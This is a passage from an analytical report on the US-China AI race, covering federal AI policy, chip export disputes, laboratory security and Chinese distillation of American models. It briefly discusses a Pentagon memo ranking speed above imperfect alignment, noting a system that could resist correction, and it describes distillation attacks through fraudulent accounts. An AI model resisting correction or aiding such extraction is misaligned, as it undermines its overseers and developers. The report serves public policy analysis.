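The comparison with the Manhattan Project also illustrates a risk of races, which is that a project can continue after the original reason for it no longer applies. The scientists who urged Roosevelt to act feared that Germany would get the bomb first. Their fear was reasonable, and they could not have checked it in 1939. Late in the war, Allied investigators discovered that Germany was nowhere near a bomb, but by then the American project no longer depended on that fear, and it went on to produce the bombs dropped on Japan.

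### What the government did instead

The Commission's next annual report, in November 2025, instead gave top place to a new federal body for economic statecraft, according to The Tribune's *US-China Commission flags 10 urgent recommendations for US Congress*. The report also called for a large national effort in quantum technology. Breaking Defense's *Congress should establish, fund new quantum tech initiative to beat China* (2025) quotes a passage on the power that leadership in quantum technology would bring, in which AI appears only in brackets.

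The same month, Trump signed an executive order launching the Genesis Mission, which he compared to the Manhattan Project in "urgency and ambition". He put it under the Department of Energy, some of whose national laboratories grew out of the wartime project. The order instructs the department to combine its supercomputers and scientific data into one platform, train AI models on the data, and use AI agents to test hypotheses and automate experiments. The intended uses include fusion, new materials, biotechnology and semiconductors. In December 2025 the department announced agreements with 24 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Nvidia.

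The Genesis Mission has little in common with what the Commission wanted, apart from the comparison and the partnership with industry. Its purpose is to speed up science with AI, not to acquire AGI. The order itself did not provide new money or a DX rating for the AI industry. The mission is even less like Aschenbrenner's Project, because the companies keep their models, compete with one another and decide for themselves when to train the next one. Some of the work could help AI developers indirectly, such as through better chips or cheaper energy.

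Helberg had suggested a more modest partnership from the start. ThePrint reports that he called energy a major bottleneck for training large models and gave faster data centre permits as an example of how government and business could work together. Faster permits require no national project, and the administration adopted the idea in its AI Action Plan.

By March 2026 the Commission's staff were also worried that China could gain a lead from the use of its models in industry. Luong argues that Chinese companies publish cheap models, which factories and robot makers then adopt, and that the data from this use could give China advantages that American laboratories would find hard to copy. A crash programme to train one enormous model would not address this. Supporters could reply that real AGI would make up for any shortage of factory data, but that reply depends on the intelligence explosion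 of premise 1 as well as the money.

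## The race in White House policy and in Congress

The Trump administration never adopted the crash programme for AGI that the Commission recommended, but its main policy documents describe AI as a race that the United States has to win. The administration mostly uses "winning" to mean market share abroad and fast adoption by the armed forces, and neither goal requires a belief that AGI is near.

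### The AI Action Plan

The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), signed in July by Trump officials Michael Kratsios, David Sacks and Marco Rubio, begins by declaring that the United States is in a race for "global dominance" in AI. It says that whoever has the largest "AI ecosystem" will set the world's standards and gain broad economic and military benefits, and it compares the AI race to the space race. The Soviet Union lost the race to the Moon in 1969 but remained a superpower for another two decades, so the comparison suggests that winning would bring much less than the decisive advantage in premise 2.

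The plan does not mention AGI or superintelligence, and some of its assumptions are hard to reconcile with either. The officials promise that AI will complement American workers rather than replace them, a strange expectation for a system that matches people at nearly all cognitive work. They think the main obstacle to AI's benefits is slow adoption by large organisations, not a shortage of better models. They also expect adversaries to soon have the dangerous capabilities found in American models. A hawk like Brose, who thinks a country that loses its lead may never regain it, would not expect adversaries to catch up so quickly.

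Most of the recommendations fit this commercial view of the race. At home, agencies would repeal rules that hinder AI, consider a state's AI laws when deciding whether to give it funding, and exempt data centres from some environmental reviews. Abroad, the Commerce Department would gather proposals for "full-stack" packages of American chips, models and applications that could be sold to any country willing to join an American alliance. The White House also encourages open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, because they could become standards in business and research around the world. This policy makes sense if the goal is for foreign companies to build on American models instead of Chinese ones, but a government that expected AGI to bring a decisive advantage would hardly want developers to publish weights that China could copy.

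The officials also want to deny adversaries advanced compute. They propose location checks on chips, closer monitoring of countries where smuggling is likely, and new controls on the components of chipmaking machines. Allies that sell China what the United States withholds could face tariffs. The plan does not specify which chips are too advanced to sell to China, and that question soon became the main dispute among hawks.

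Transformer reported that a Chinese participant at a conference in Shanghai that summer complained that the plan's opening line made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety rules.

### The Department of War's strategy

The Department of War (2026), as the administration calls the Defense Department, issued its own strategy on 9 January 2026 in a six-page memo from Secretary Pete Hegseth. He writes that military AI will be a race "for the foreseeable future" and that "speed wins", but he doesn't describe a finish line. He wants a lead in putting AI to use, and would measure it by how quickly units adopt and update new systems. On this he agrees with critics who think adoption matters more than having the best model, and he wants to remove the delays they complain about.

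Hegseth starts with seven "pace-setting" projects. In Swarm Forge, elite units and technology companies look for new ways to fight with AI. Agent Network develops AI agents to help commanders plan campaigns and strike targets. Open Arsenal aims to turn intelligence into weapons "in hours not years", and GenAI.mil gives three million soldiers and civilians access to leading models. Each project has a single leader, reports monthly and must hold its first demonstration within six months.

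His other orders affect the whole department:

- The armed forces must be able to use the newest commercial models within 30 days of their public release, and this becomes a main criterion for buying AI.
- A monthly "Barrier Removal Board" can waive any requirement that is not in a statute.
- Every new AI contract must allow "any lawful use" within 180 days, the demand that led to the dispute with Anthropic.

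Hegseth also prefers competition between small teams to central planning, whereas Aschenbrenner wanted to merge the laboratories into one project. AGI does not appear in the memo. A classified annex covers further initiatives, so the public text may not show everything the department is preparing for.

In the memo's most controversial sentence, Hegseth writes that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment is the degree to which an AI system does what its developers and users intend. Hegseth does not estimate either risk. His judgment is defensible for many of the tools the department uses now, because an army may reasonably accept flawed equipment when waiting for something better is more dangerous. It would be much harder to defend for a system that could resist correction. But Hegseth does not say at what level of capability the balance would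 change, and he wants each new model within a month of its release, so his rule would also apply to far more capable systems.

The Decoder's *The Pentagon's new AI playbook treats slow adoption as a bigger risk* reports that a strategy for warships and Marine units makes the same trade-off. The models used by those ships and units would have to keep working while an enemy jams communications, when outside experts could not correct them. The White House was more careful in the AI Action Plan. It acknowledged that developers often cannot explain why a model produced an output, warned that this makes AI hard to use where lives are at stake, and asked for research on understanding and controlling it.

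### Should America sell chips to China?

Sacks and Nvidia want to sell American chips to China. Jensen Huang, who ran Nvidia until November 2026, said in April that conceding the Chinese market would be "a disservice to our country", according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). The argument is that Chinese developers who use American chips also write their software for those chips and will probably buy the next generation too, so their money supports American research instead of Huawei's. On this view, if Washington cuts them off, Huawei gains the customers it needs to compete worldwide.

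On 2 December 2025 Chhabra, Anthropic's head of national security, made the opposite case to a Senate subcommittee. *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership* (Chhabra, 2025) names energy, talent and compute as the resources that decide who leads. China added more than 400 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2024, over ten times as much as the United States, and it trains far more scientists and engineers. It "meaningfully lags only on compute", so chips are the most useful input for Washington to withhold.

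Chhabra also wants the world to use American AI, but he means American models running on American chips in American data centres. A Chinese company that buys Nvidia's chips can use them to offer foreign customers a rival product. He thinks this happened with 5G networks, where foreign suppliers filled the gaps in China's technology until its subsidised companies were strong enough to push competitors out. He thinks it was foolish to let China into the World Trade Organization, and argues that relaxing the chip controls will look just as foolish if AI keeps improving at its current pace.

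Chhabra probably overstated the gap in production. He told the senators that American designers' AI chips likely outnumbered Chinese ones by about a hundred to one. Chinese suppliers delivered 1.65 million AI chips in 2025, according to IDC figures in Tom's Hardware, so his ratio would put the American total at about 165 million. He may have been counting only advanced chips made inside China. The gap is still large, as the Council on Foreign Relations' figures for Huawei showed.

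The two sides differ mainly on the first three premises.

| | Sell chips to China | Withhold them |
|---|---|---|
| Main supporters | Sacks, Nvidia | Anthropic, members of Congress from both parties |
| What winning means | The world runs on American technology | American AI stays well ahead of China's |
| Premise 1: AGI may come soon | Not needed, and some supporters reject it | Anthropic accepts it, but others need not |
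| Premise 2: the leader gains a decisive advantage | Replaced by an advantage in customers and standards | Anthropic accepts a version of it |
| Premise 3: China can compete | Yes, and a ban would speed up its chip industry | Yes, if it can get enough compute |

Both sides accept at least a mild form of premise 4, that American leadership is better than Chinese leadership. They disagree more about premise 6, the claim that the United States can protect its lead. Anthropic sees an advanced chip in a Chinese data centre as a leak, much like a stolen algorithm, while Nvidia sees it as a sale that strengthens the American position. Neither side's argument about chips depends on premise 7.

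Members of Congress from both parties supported restricting chip sales to China. Pete Ricketts, the Republican who chaired the hearing, and Chris Coons, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, introduced the SAFE Chips Act the same week. It would bar the Commerce Department for 30 months from licensing any chip more advanced than those China could already buy. The GAIN AI Act, sponsored by the Republican Jim Banks and the Democrat Elizabeth Warren, would make chipmakers serve American customers before Chinese ones. The Senate put it in its annual defence bill, but Congress left it out of the final version that December.

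In January 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee voted 42 to 2 for the AI OVERWATCH Act, which would let Congress block chip sales much as it can block arms sales. The full House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to chips that foreign adversaries use over the internet, by 369 votes to 22. A legislator could support such bills without considering AGI, on the grounds that better chips would help the Chinese military break codes or choose targets.

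### What happened to the H200

Later in December 2025, after a meeting with Xi Jinping, Trump announced that approved Chinese customers could buy Nvidia's H200, a chip now two generations behind the company's best. The Commerce Department turned this into a rule in January. According to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026), officials would judge each application separately instead of presuming a refusal. Sales to China could not exceed half the quantity sold in the United States, and an independent laboratory had to test the chips. The sales also could not reduce the supply for American customers, a condition close to the main requirement of the GAIN AI Act.

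The government took its 25% share as a tariff when the chips entered the United States on their way from TSMC's factories in Taiwan to China. The Constitution forbids taxes on exports, which may be why the chips were routed through the United States. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, defended the sales, saying they would strengthen "the American technology ecosystem".

A 25% charge is reasonable for an ordinary product, but poor compensation for something that could help a rival dominate the world. Amodei made a similar objection in *The Adolescence of Technology*, comparing the sale of chips to China to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea and then boasting that Boeing had made the casings. The comparison assumes much of what is in dispute. Chips can also run a hospital's software, and China can make weaker ones itself. The United States can refuse to sell China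 more chips, but those already sold will keep working, and Amodei is right that their American origin gives Washington little control over their use.

Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China* reports that Washington approved ten Chinese buyers for the H200, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, but that Beijing restricted imports to reduce the country's dependence on American technology. Several large companies obtained about 10,000 chips each. By November 2026, some 600,000 more were being held in Hong Kong because the Chinese government had not approved large-scale imports. That is equivalent to 15% of the roughly four million AI chips sold in China in 2025.

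Nvidia sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips to China in the quarter that ended in October, then announced on 17 November, without explanation, that it had stopped shipping them. The week before, the company had replaced Huang, the leading advocate of the sales. The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026) quotes a Georgetown University researcher who said that China had already been refusing most deliveries.

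This outcome weakens the argument for selling, which assumes that China will accept dependence on American chips if Washington allows it. Chhabra had told the senators that the Communist Party would tolerate only other countries' dependence on China, and Beijing's behaviour fits his prediction. But hawks who want to withhold chips must also explain why, if China lacks compute and its government is racing to AGI, Beijing left 600,000 useful chips in a warehouse. Chinese leaders may think that self-sufficiency will win a longer contest or that their companies can get enough compute elsewhere, or they may not be racing to AGI.

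Some of that compute comes from abroad. On 16 November the Trump administration moved to restrict the sale of advanced chips to foreign data centres that would give Chinese companies remote access, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*. The House had voted to close this gap in January. The investment bank Jefferies estimated that the rules could cost Nvidia $44 billion to $62 billion in data-centre revenue next year, roughly five to six times what licensed sales to China would bring in at October's rate. If the estimate is roughly right, the public dispute over the H200 was about the smaller of China's two routes to Nvidia's chips. Nvidia expects no overall loss because other customers are waiting for the chips. China has promised unspecified countermeasures.

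### Did companies sell Washington the race?

The Transformer writer bases this account of the lobbying on a forthcoming paper co-written with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher on AI risk, and two others. They argue that technology companies have used the race with China to seek contracts, attract investment and avoid regulation.

Wang told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States. His later advertisement, in 2025, directed readers to a letter with a five-point plan for winning the "AI War". His company, Scale AI, received a $249 million Pentagon deal in 2022, and Palantir, whose chief executive gave similar warnings, won contracts worth up to $10 billion. The Pentagon's budget request for AI rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024.

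Other companies cited competition with China to argue against regulation. Samm Sacks, an analyst at the think tank New America, told Transformer that in Washington you can "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done". In 2024 California considered SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers to safety-test their most powerful models before release. A website funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz warned that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". A group funded by Meta ran advertisements on the same theme in 2025, while its head campaigned against state AI laws. OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its suggestions for the AI Action Plan, including to argue for looser copyright rules for training data.

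None of this refutes the argument for racing. Whether AI could find every Chinese submarine, or whether compute limits Chinese developers, does not depend on who profits from the answer. Companies with money at stake also disagree. Nvidia cites China as a reason for selling chips and Anthropic cites it as a reason for withholding them, so their financial interests alone can't establish which of them is wrong. The critics have connections too. Transformer discloses that its main funder, formerly called Open Philanthropy, also supported think tanks that helped shape the Biden administration's chip controls.

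A speaker's motive matters when officials have to take the speaker's word, as with Altman's 2017 claim about a Chinese AGI project. Motives also affect which arguments officials hear most often, because companies pay to publicise the ones that help them.

The lobbying is often weakest when it argues that the race justifies the policy a company wants. Someone who accepts all seven premises can still ask why a few weeks of safety testing would hand China a lead of about six months. Premise 7, that the winner can control what it builds, is also a reason to test.

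### The White House Accord and the Super Intelligence Force

Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. It provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). No court can enforce the accord, which Trump described as "morally binding". Trump was refusing to slow the companies down at the time, and the accord makes them largely responsible for premise 7.

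The same day, Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" in most official documents, according to STL.News' *Trump Creates 'Super Intelligence Force' for AI Policy* (2026). Eastern Eye's *Trump's AI power move* reports that the order describes the best current systems as too advanced for the old term and asks officials to propose a federal definition of the new one. Until that definition exists, an official who promises American leadership in superintelligence may just mean leadership in AI. The administration has adopted Aschenbrenner's word but not his claim that superintelligence is different in kind from everything before it.

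On 4 October Trump created the Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy and keep the United States ahead. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it with three other officials. Townhall's *President Trump Names Jay Clayton As AI Czar* (2026) quotes him as saying that "the risk of not being first is high", because it increases the dangers from adversaries, while being first would help the country deal with them. This is close to the security hawks' argument, but it would fit any of the three meanings of "race".

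The Force has 120 days to report on the risks and opportunities of AI and recommend the government's role in overseeing it. It will also review how agencies learn about AI-related hacks and failures. Emil Michael, one of its leaders, will help judge AI's risks while his Pentagon office runs the board that removes obstacles to faster adoption.

The Justice Department has since set up its own task force, announced on 5 November. Bracewell's *The Implications Of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026), a law firm's analysis, says it will coordinate investigations into the misuse of AI by foreign states, criminal organisations and fraudsters. The task force will also advise on laws that promote innovation "without burdensome regulation", and act as the department's main contact with Clayton's group. The Force's own report is due at the start of February 2027.

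## Securing the laboratories against theft

The plans of Aschenbrenner, Amodei and the Trump administration all assume that the United States can protect what its laboratories develop (premise 6). If China can copy each American advance soon after it happens, American companies are paying for both countries' programmes, and when they work faster, both programmes speed up.

### What a rival could take

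A model's weights are the most complete thing a thief could steal from a laboratory. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) points out that they combine everything that went into the model: data, methods, and a training run that reportedly cost $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief who has the weights needs little more than chips to run the model, and can ignore the developer's safeguards. But weights are easier to guard than most secrets, because they fill terabytes and few employees need to read the whole file.

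Algorithmic secrets, the unpublished methods that make training more efficient or models more capable, are harder to protect. They exist in code, documents, messages and people's heads, and an expert can explain some of them in a short conversation. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, report that between 2012 and 2023 better methods halved the compute needed for a given performance about every eight months. At that rate, a secret that makes training ten times as efficient is worth

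8 × log₂ 10 ≈ 27 months

of ordinary progress to a rival that could not have found it alone. The rival can also use it in every later model, whereas stolen weights go out of date.

Distillation, or training a model on a stronger one's answers, does not require a break-in. But it can give a company only the abilities that the stronger model's developer already sells.

| What the rival takes | What it saves | What it still needs | Why it is hard to stop |
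|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | The whole cost of training that model | Chips to run it | A foreign state can spend heavily on one theft |
| Algorithmic secrets | Compute in every later training run | Chips and data to train its own models | Many people know them, and people talk |
| Abilities, through distillation | Part of the work behind particular skills | A fairly good model of its own, and access to the stronger one | The developer sells the same answers to customers |

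If China stole the weights of an American model but had a tenth of the United States' compute, it could run only about a tenth as many copies. In *America's Superintelligence Project*, Jeremie and Edouard Harris of the consultancy Gladstone AI therefore call for the United States to keep a decisive lead in both models and the compute to run them.

### Aschenbrenner's warning

In the "Lock Down the Labs" chapter of *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner (2024) writes that thousands of people at the leading laboratories knew the most important secrets, with hardly any background checks. He adds that they kept material on online services that were easy to hack and gossiped at parties in San Francisco. Google DeepMind, which he thought might have the best security, rated its own security at level 0 on a scale from 0 to 4.

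In 2024 he considered the secrets more urgent to protect than the weights. GPT-4's weights would not have helped China much without the methods used to build it, but researchers might already have been developing the methods that would lead to AGI. If American laboratories kept those methods to themselves, he expected the advantage to equal having 10 to 100 times as much compute. By comparison, he thought export controls raised Chinese laboratories' computing costs perhaps threefold.

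He predicted that the key breakthroughs would leak to China within 12 to 24 months. That period ended in June 2026, and it is not publicly known whether he was right. A Chinese company that used a stolen method would have no reason to announce it, and one that published a similar method might have invented it itself. The Harrises illustrate how valuable a simple idea can be with three techniques that DeepSeek published with its V3 model, which they say made the model more than ten times as efficient. The example also suggests that Chinese researchers can find such ideas without stealing them.

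Model weights become more important as AI approaches human level. Aschenbrenner's greatest fear is that China will steal the weights of an automated AI researcher just before an intelligence explosion. China could then start an explosion of its own, even if it had been far behind, and both countries would rush through it with no time for safety. The theft would turn a comfortable American lead into the close race he considers most dangerous.

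He thinks laboratories could stop ordinary industrial espionage by themselves but would need the government's help against an all-out Chinese effort. An unnamed security expert estimated that even after a crash programme by a private company, China could probably still take the weights if that were its top priority. Aschenbrenner's list of what would be necessary includes:

- data centres with no connection to outside networks and guards like those of a military base
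- offices built for classified work, where all researchers would have to stay
- strict vetting, constant monitoring and less freedom to leave the job
- approval from several people before anyone runs code
- regular attempts by the National Security Agency (NSA) to break in

Aschenbrenner wants the same protection for the data centres that run finished models. This conflicts with the companies' business, because a data centre with no outside connection cannot serve customers over the internet. RAND also notes that the need for online access limits how far a company can isolate a model. A laboratory could still isolate an unreleased model used only for its own research, the kind Aschenbrenner worries about most.

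Aschenbrenner gives two examples to show that secrecy can work. Trading firms keep their methods secret, even though an employee could give them away in an hour's conversation. And in 1940 Leo Szilard persuaded Enrico Fermi not to publish measurements suggesting that graphite would work in a reactor. The German physicist Walther Bothe then got the same measurement wrong. Aschenbrenner says this led the German project to choose heavy water instead, and that the project never recovered. Keeping one result secret may have mattered a great deal, but only because the Germans also made a mistake. The Manhattan Project's secrecy later failed against the Soviet Union, which had a spy at Los Alamos.

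### How much of the espionage is public?

The Harrises spent 12 months investigating and interviewed more than 100 specialists, including former special forces soldiers, intelligence officers, former government hackers, and researchers and executives from the leading laboratories. In November 2024 they toured an AI data centre with a team of former special forces and intelligence people.

The public cases that proponents cite are real but much narrower than their claim that China has almost certainly penetrated every leading laboratory. Chinese hackers sent deceptive emails to OpenAI employees. Other Chinese hackers, backed by the state, obtained a Microsoft cryptographic key that opened customers' encrypted data. In 2024 American prosecutors charged a Google engineer with stealing AI secrets. According to the indictment, which Aschenbrenner quotes, the engineer pasted material from Google's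 files into the Notes application on his company laptop, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded them to his own account. Aschenbrenner thinks Google caught him only because he was also careless in other ways, such as founding a prominent start-up in China.

These cases show that Chinese agencies want American AI and that one employee can take a lot of it. They do not show that China is inside every laboratory, a claim for which the Harrises rely on unnamed sources. A former defence official with long experience of counterintelligence gave them that assessment. A former intelligence official told them that unpublished Google research had circulated among university students in China. A former OpenAI researcher described two security flaws that, together, would have let someone copy the company's most valuable weights undetected. He said that managers knew about the flaws and left them in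 place for months.

The Harrises also blacked out many passages, which makes sense when a passage explains how to wreck a data centre. Their sources may well know of cases they cannot discuss. But readers cannot tell whether "almost certainly" is based on a known agent in each company or on an experienced official's reasonable suspicion.

The Harrises claim that until the laboratories are secure, "there is no lead for us to lose". Yet Chinese models were about six and a half months behind American ones in late 2026. The Harrises recommend assuming that China already has every American algorithmic secret. If so, something else must be holding Chinese companies back, most likely a shortage of chips, and spies cannot steal that part of the lead. Otherwise, the laboratories are more secure than the Harrises think.

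Sabotage is a separate danger, and Aschenbrenner says little about it. A former special forces soldier estimated that an attack costing less than $20,000 could destroy a key component of a data centre, and the site's head of security thought repairs would take at least six months. The Harrises conclude that $20,000 to $30,000 could shut down a $2 billion site for that long. They imagine China stealing a nearly finished system, sabotaging the laboratory that built it, and completing the work first.

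The Harrises would have the NSA test every leading laboratory's defences, and the government brief the companies regularly on threats. They want American-made replacements for vulnerable parts, such as the small control chips on servers. One Taiwanese company makes 70% of these chips. New data centres would need shielding to prevent anyone from reconstructing secrets from stray electrical signals or sound. The Harrises also want intelligence agencies to disrupt similar projects abroad. That would go well beyond protecting American laboratories, and China could use it to justify its own sabotage.

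### Five levels of security

RAND's 2024 study provides the usual yardstick for laboratory security. RAND interviewed 32 experts, 14 of them senior staff at leading AI companies, and worked out how different attackers might obtain a model's weights. The study lists 38 distinct methods, according to *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by Irregular, a security company whose chief executive co-wrote the study. Each of the study's security levels (SLs) corresponds to the attackers it should stop.

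| Level | Attackers it should stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 and SL2 | Opportunistic attackers, such as petty criminals after money |
| SL3 | Organised crime, terrorist groups and disloyal employees |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by the most capable state agencies |
| SL5 | Those agencies' top-priority operations |

The Harrises think superintelligence would almost certainly need SL5. An expert who works with the laboratories told them that the next generation of models might already need SL4, which would take at least 18 months to two years to reach. SL5 would almost certainly require entirely new data centres.

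METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a 2025 comparison, found that 11 company policies covered the security of model weights. However, *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* noted that only Anthropic said it wanted to keep out foreign states. Google DeepMind's plans went no higher than SL4. Anthropic promised a standard close to SL5 by the time AI could dramatically speed up progress, which it defined as roughly 2.5 times the normal rate of algorithmic progress. The writer doubted that Anthropic would be ready in time, and the company has since rewritten its policy. METR estimates that Anthropic's progress has doubled in speed. This is not quite the same measure, but it suggests that the old deadline would now be close.

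*Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 commentary, puts the leading companies at roughly SL3. If that is right, their security has clearly improved since 2024, but they are still vulnerable to the attacker in premise 6. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* says that company safety frameworks have "weak teeth" and sometimes lack genuinely independent audits, so outsiders have little to check this estimate against, and it was itself made by an outsider.

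Two breaches described in the same commentary show how attackers can learn about a company's technology or use its models without copying the weights, even when the weights are strongly protected. In 2023 a hacker reportedly entered OpenAI's internal messaging system and learned details of its technology. In April 2026 a group of unauthorised users reportedly used Anthropic's Mythos Preview through a contractor's access on the day the company began the model's limited release.

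### How much does distillation explain?

The most detailed public evidence of copying concerns distillation. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), three Chinese companies had more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million, Moonshot AI for over 3.4 million and DeepSeek for over 150,000. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, so the companies used resellers. One reseller ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the distillation requests with those of ordinary customers.

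The companies mainly wanted Claude's skill at coding, using software tools and reasoning. DeepSeek asked Claude to write out the step-by-step reasoning behind finished answers, which made good training material. It also had Claude answer politically sensitive questions in ways that would satisfy Chinese censors. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

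Anthropic identified the companies from internet addresses, details attached to the requests, and in some cases reports from other firms that had seen the same behaviour. Some of these details matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. This is fairly good evidence that the copying happened, though it comes from the company that says it was copied. None of the three companies had responded publicly when TechInformed reported the accusation.

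The White House made a similar charge on 23 April 2026. Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, sent federal agencies a memo accusing mostly China-based actors of systematically extracting abilities from American models, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). He promised to share intelligence with the companies and consider ways to hold the culprits accountable. But the memo is not binding and names no sanctions, The Next Web's *White House accuses China of industrial-scale AI model distillation* reports. The day before the memo, a House committee had approved a bill that would create a public list of offenders and authorise sanctions against them. A commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai attributes the US campaign to American unease about China's progress, especially in open-source models.

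Anthropic claims that Chinese advances depend "in significant part" on abilities taken from American models. Chhabra's estimate that the American lead would be 18 months without distillation implies much the same. If that is right, distillation is the largest known leak. It would also mean, as Anthropic wants readers to conclude, that export controls are working better than they seem to be.

It is unclear how much the Chinese companies gain from distillation. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* argues for sanctions on them but concedes that the public record does not show how central distillation is to any of them. Kratsios himself wrote, as quoted in Asia Times, that models made this way "do not replicate the full performance of the original". DeepSeek, whose success worried Washington most, accounted for less than 1% of the exchanges Anthropic counted.

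The amount of text is also small. If an exchange averages 1,000 words, 16 million exchanges contain 16 billion words. RAND repeats a rumour that OpenAI trained GPT-4 on more than ten terabytes of data, which at six bytes a word is about 1.7 trillion words, roughly a hundred times as many. The copied answers could not have replaced the basic training of a large model, but they could have greatly improved particular skills, which takes far less text, and spared the developer the expense of producing good examples of reasoning or coding. The evidence therefore fits a large saving in the last stages of training better than a wholesale copy of the model.

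Securing the laboratories would not stop distillation, because copiers use the same service as paying customers. Companies can look for suspicious patterns, check who opens accounts and warn one another, although Just Security reports that uncertainty about competition law has limited these warnings. The most reliable defence is to keep the best model off the market, as Anthropic did at first with Mythos. That would reduce the company's revenue and frustrate officials who want the world to run on American AI.

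### What security costs

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues extend RAND's scale to algorithmic secrets and find that the first two levels impose little burden on a company. The third adds programmes to catch disloyal insiders and stricter separation of computer networks. At the fourth and fifth, researchers would work in shielded rooms, know only their own part of the project, and accept limits on travel and communication. Productivity would fall more than it would from protecting weights, because researchers discuss the algorithmic secrets every day.

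Aschenbrenner makes a good case for moderate security measures, even if they slow research. He argues that a 10% slowdown could ruin a laboratory that accepted it alone, but that the country would be better off if every laboratory accepted it. Research at 90% of full speed is worth more, if the United States keeps the results, than research at full speed that China steals.

Security measures extend the American lead over China only if they slow China more than they slow the United States, and nobody has published a good estimate of either effect. If they slowed American research by 10%, a figure Aschenbrenner uses as an illustration, the United States would lose 1.2 months of progress a year. If they did nothing to slow China, a lead of six and a half months would then disappear in a little over five years. With a 50% slowdown, it would disappear in 13 months.

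Vetting would also leave the laboratories with fewer researchers to choose from. A senior researcher told the Harrises that well over half of the research staff at leading laboratories were born abroad and that many were Chinese nationals. Chinese intelligence, they write, pressures such people through relatives in China, starting with a relative's health care or career and going as far as imprisonment. It also targets some American citizens of Chinese origin. Excluding everyone with family in China would remove some of the best researchers, most of whom have presumably done nothing wrong, and some might go to work for Chinese companies instead. The Harrises would rather find faster ways to clear foreign researchers, but they accept a direct trade-off between security and talent.

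Secrecy also protects laboratories from criticism. OpenAI fired Aschenbrenner in 2024, allegedly for leaking, after he wrote an internal memo about its poor security. A former researcher told the Harrises that laboratories were trying to crack down on staff they suspected of talking to the government. Stricter rules against leaks would make such crackdowns easier. Government inspectors with security clearances could see what the public could not, but independent researchers would find it harder to check whether a company could control its AI. Those researchers already cannot examine the evidence Anthropic redacted from METR's assessment.

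In June 2026 President Trump ordered the armed forces and intelligence agencies to adopt advanced AI faster and to protect leading models from foreign theft, according to The Next Web's *Trump orders the military to adopt AI faster*.

### Race now, or secure the laboratories first?

Aschenbrenner treats security as part of the race. In 2024 he thought that Beijing did not yet grasp the importance of AGI and so was not trying its hardest to steal it. He concluded that American laboratories did not need perfect security immediately and could keep building as long as their defenses stayed ahead of Chinese espionage as it intensified. Good security would also lengthen the American lead without faster development, leaving more time for caution later. A hawk can add that a pause to fix security would not stop China's own research.

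The same facts can support delay, since a country cannot steal a system that nobody has built. If China gets each American advance soon afterwards, the United States loses little of its lead by slowing down, because China slows down too, while every breakthrough in an insecure laboratory brings a Chinese superintelligence closer. Aschenbrenner recognises this problem. He writes that if the laboratories are not secure on the eve of superintelligence, the United States will have to either press ahead and hand superintelligence to China, or wait and risk losing its lead. He wanted work on security to start early so that nobody would face that choice.

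If the leading companies are still at SL3 and AGI is a year or two away, they will soon have to decide whether to wait for better security. Reaching SL4 could take 18 months, almost three times the current American lead. Waiting would put China well ahead if it can advance at the American pace by itself, but would set the United States back much less if much of China's progress comes from copying. The distillation figures don't show how much China depends on copying. The penetration that the Harrises allege would matter even more if it could be confirmed.

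A narrower delay would avoid part of the problem. Laboratories could keep improving and selling ordinary models, whose weights soon lose their value, but would wait to build an automated AI researcher until they had an isolated data centre to keep it in. This would protect the system whose theft Aschenbrenner fears most, but not the algorithmic secrets that researchers discovered in the meantime. It would also require a rule for all the laboratories, because a laboratory that waited alone would fall behind its American competitors.

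## Whether China is racing to AGI, and how far behind it is

How much the United States would lose by waiting depends on how hard China is trying to build AGI and how close it is. Premise 3, that China can and will compete for AGI, covers both.

Hawks often conflate three claims about China: that it wants to lead in AI, that its government is directing a programme to build AGI, and that it would use AGI to dominate other countries. China's leaders say they want to lead in AI. There is little public evidence of a state AGI programme, and the claim about domination is based mostly on what the Chinese government does in other fields.

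### The ambition to lead

The State Council's 2017 plan aimed for China to lead the world in AI by 2030. In April 2025, the Politburo, the Communist Party's top two dozen officials, held its first study session on AI since 2018. According to the state news agency Xinhua's summary, *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025), Xi Jinping told them how to "win superiority in the field of AI". He wanted China to master advanced chips and basic software so that it would not depend on foreigners, and he admitted that it was still behind in some areas. ChinaTalk considers the summary worth reading closely, despite its stiff party language, because Xi so rarely speaks about AI himself.

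Hawks can fairly cite this speech as evidence of rivalry. But Xi also told officials to be "strongly oriented toward applications", and he called for monitoring, early warning and emergency plans to deal with unprecedented risks. The summary does not mention AGI.

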